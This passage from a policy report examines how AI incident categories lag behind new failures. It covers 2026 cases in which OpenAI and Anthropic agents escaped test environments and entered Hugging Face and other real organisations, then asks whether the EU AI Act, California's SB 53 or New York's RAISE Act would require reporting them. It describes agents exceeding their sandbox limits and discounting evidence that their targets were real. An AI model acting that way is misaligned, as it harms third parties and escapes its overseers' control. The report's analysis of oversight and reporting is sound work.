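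The cause was also unclear at first. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. By 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the targets were real. A coder working from the July account would have filed the incidents under a mistake by the testers, while one working from the September account would have added a fault in the model or chosen that instead.

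That is a reason to issue one broad category for agents that leave a test environment and to wait before dividing it by cause.

#### Whether anyone would have known

Without voluntary disclosure, the public would probably have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion but not of Anthropic's incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI took responsibility. It had already recognised that an AI agent was behind the attack, though it may not have known whose.

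By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations affected by its incidents, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic itself had missed the incidents for up to three months. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had reached a real organisation. It carried out the review only because of OpenAI's disclosure, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports.

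The cases at Anthropic became known because one victim was alert, one developer admitted responsibility and a second chose to check its own records. Other developers may have similar incidents in test records that they have not searched or published. The growing number of cases between July and September therefore reflects how many companies looked more than how often agents escape.

Regulators can investigate a failure that has no category. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an official investigation by Alabama. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Counting such failures does require a category, and whether regulators will ever have a count depends largely on what the law requires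 companies to report.

### What the law counts as an incident

Three laws written before the summer of 2026 require, or will soon require, developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Applies from | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
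| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can change the definition | European Parliament and Council | State legislature | State legislature |

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

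- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list specifies which harms a company must report, whatever kind of failure caused them. A company must report a death, for example, whether it came from a familiar software fault or from something nobody had seen before. This avoids the main cause of classification lag, because officials do not have to recognise a new type of failure before they can receive reports of it. But officials who count the reports by harm will not see the new type unless they also read the narratives.

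California's definition is narrower. SB 53 covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- there is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

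A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This list names particular kinds of failure as well as harms, so a new kind of failure can fall outside it even if it does considerable damage.

New York's definition closely follows California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the act into line with California's. This makes it easier for companies to comply with both, but it removed the wording that came closest to describing the test incidents.

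#### How fast the lists can change

None of these definitions has anything like the ICD's blank codes. The European Commission can amend some annexes of the AI Act by itself, including the list of high-risk uses, but the definition of a serious incident is in the main text, so changing it requires a new law. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, although a small amendment could be much quicker. In the meantime, the Commission can issue guidance to clarify the four harms, but not to add a fifth.

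California's legislature can act faster, since SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months. The law also requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of which incidents they must report. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act, which may let it interpret the definition without waiting for legislators.

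California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information starting in 2027. If the summary gives only a total for each of the four events, nobody outside the office will be able to look for new kinds of failure within them.

#### The three cases under the three laws

| Failure | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
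| Suicide after long chatbot conversations | Probably covered, if the chatbot contributed | Probably not covered |
| Delusions without physical harm | Covered if the harm to health is serious | Not covered |
| Invented citations in court | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Agents that enter real systems during tests | Disputed | Probably not covered |

The EU's definition fits the chatbot cases best. Harm to health includes mental harm under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, and the word "indirectly" allows for other causes, such as an existing illness. The definition is hard to apply in practice because the developer has to learn of the death and accept that its chatbot may have played a part. Under the American laws, a suicide would count only if a conversation amounted to "loss of control", which is a strained reading when the chatbot was answering its user much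 as designed.

Invented citations could in theory fall under the EU's third harm, because the right to a fair trial is a fundamental right. The OECD monitor used similar reasoning for the Chicago case. But a lawyer's mistake that the other side catches is unlikely to breach the obligations the Act refers to. The Act's high-risk rules cover AI that judges use to research and apply the law, but not AI that lawyers use.

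The test incidents did not kill or injure anyone, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only California's clause on deception could therefore apply. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations, but the company says they did not try to deceive it. OpenAI's models got past the limits of their test environment, so a regulator could argue that the clause applies, but it would also have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could have kept most of these incidents quiet without breaking either state's reporting rule, though laws on data breaches might still have applied.

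#### The research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the EU's rules don't apply to these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". On a plain reading, the Act doesn't cover an incident during a test of an unreleased model, however much damage the incident does.

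Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies that the agents entered were real, but Anthropic meant its tests to be simulations. A court would have to decide whether the rule covers a test that reaches the real world by accident.

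A better argument against the exemption concerns the word "prior". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats all development after a model's main training run as part of the same model's life, and expects developers to manage serious risks throughout it. If a test version and a released product come from the same run, the developer may already have duties for both, though the guidelines are not binding on courts.

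The exemption also ends on the day a model is released, so the date of each test matters. Anthropic has not published the test dates for its first three incidents, so the AI Incident Database's editor had to use the date of disclosure, which doesn't show whether a model was already on the market when it was tested.

The Commission's plan to open investigations suggests that it doesn't think the exemption fully settles the question. If it does, the EU's incident reports will leave out failures from the period when developers know least about what a model can do. The MIT scheme has a field for whether an incident occurred before or after release, so a tracker that uses it can record test incidents separately.

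### A range for the lag

Together with prompt injection, there are now four AI failure types with usable dates.

| Failure type | Start | First category of its own | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Naming, September 2022 | CWE entry, November 2024 | 26 |
| Invented citations | First objection, March 2023 | Charlotin's list, April 2025 | 25 |
| Chatbot-related delusions and self-harm | First reported death, March 2023 | None by December 2026 | More than 44 |
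| Agents that leave a test environment | Earliest dated incident, April 2026 | None by December 2026 | More than 7 |

Based on these figures, new kinds of AI failure have gone from about two years to more than three and a half years without their own category. Routine use of a new category takes longer. More than a year after CWE-1427 came out, coders were still putting most prompt injection flaws under older codes, and no general tracker uses a separate category for invented citations.

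The range of delays depends heavily on what counts as a category. If a broad subdomain such as "Overreliance and unsafe use" counts, the chatbot cases had a category after only about 17 months. If a private list by one researcher doesn't count, invented citations also still lack a category after more than 44 months, and prompt injection is the only one of the four failures that has its own.

Four cases are too few to estimate the median lag precisely. Suppose someone picked four failure types at random and followed each until it got a category. Each lag would have an even chance of being longer than the true median. All four would be longer one time in 16 and all four shorter one time in 16, so even the full range from the shortest lag to the longest would miss the median one time in eight. Here, two of the four failure types still have no category, so the upper end of the range is unknown.

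These four were not picked at random either. Each became famous, so it probably got a category sooner than an obscure failure would. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has named.

The observation period is also short. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so no failure that depends on it can have gone without its own category for much more than four years. Fentanyl deaths in the United States have gone more than twelve years without their own mortality code. If some AI failures take that long to get a category, the data can't show it before the mid-2030s.
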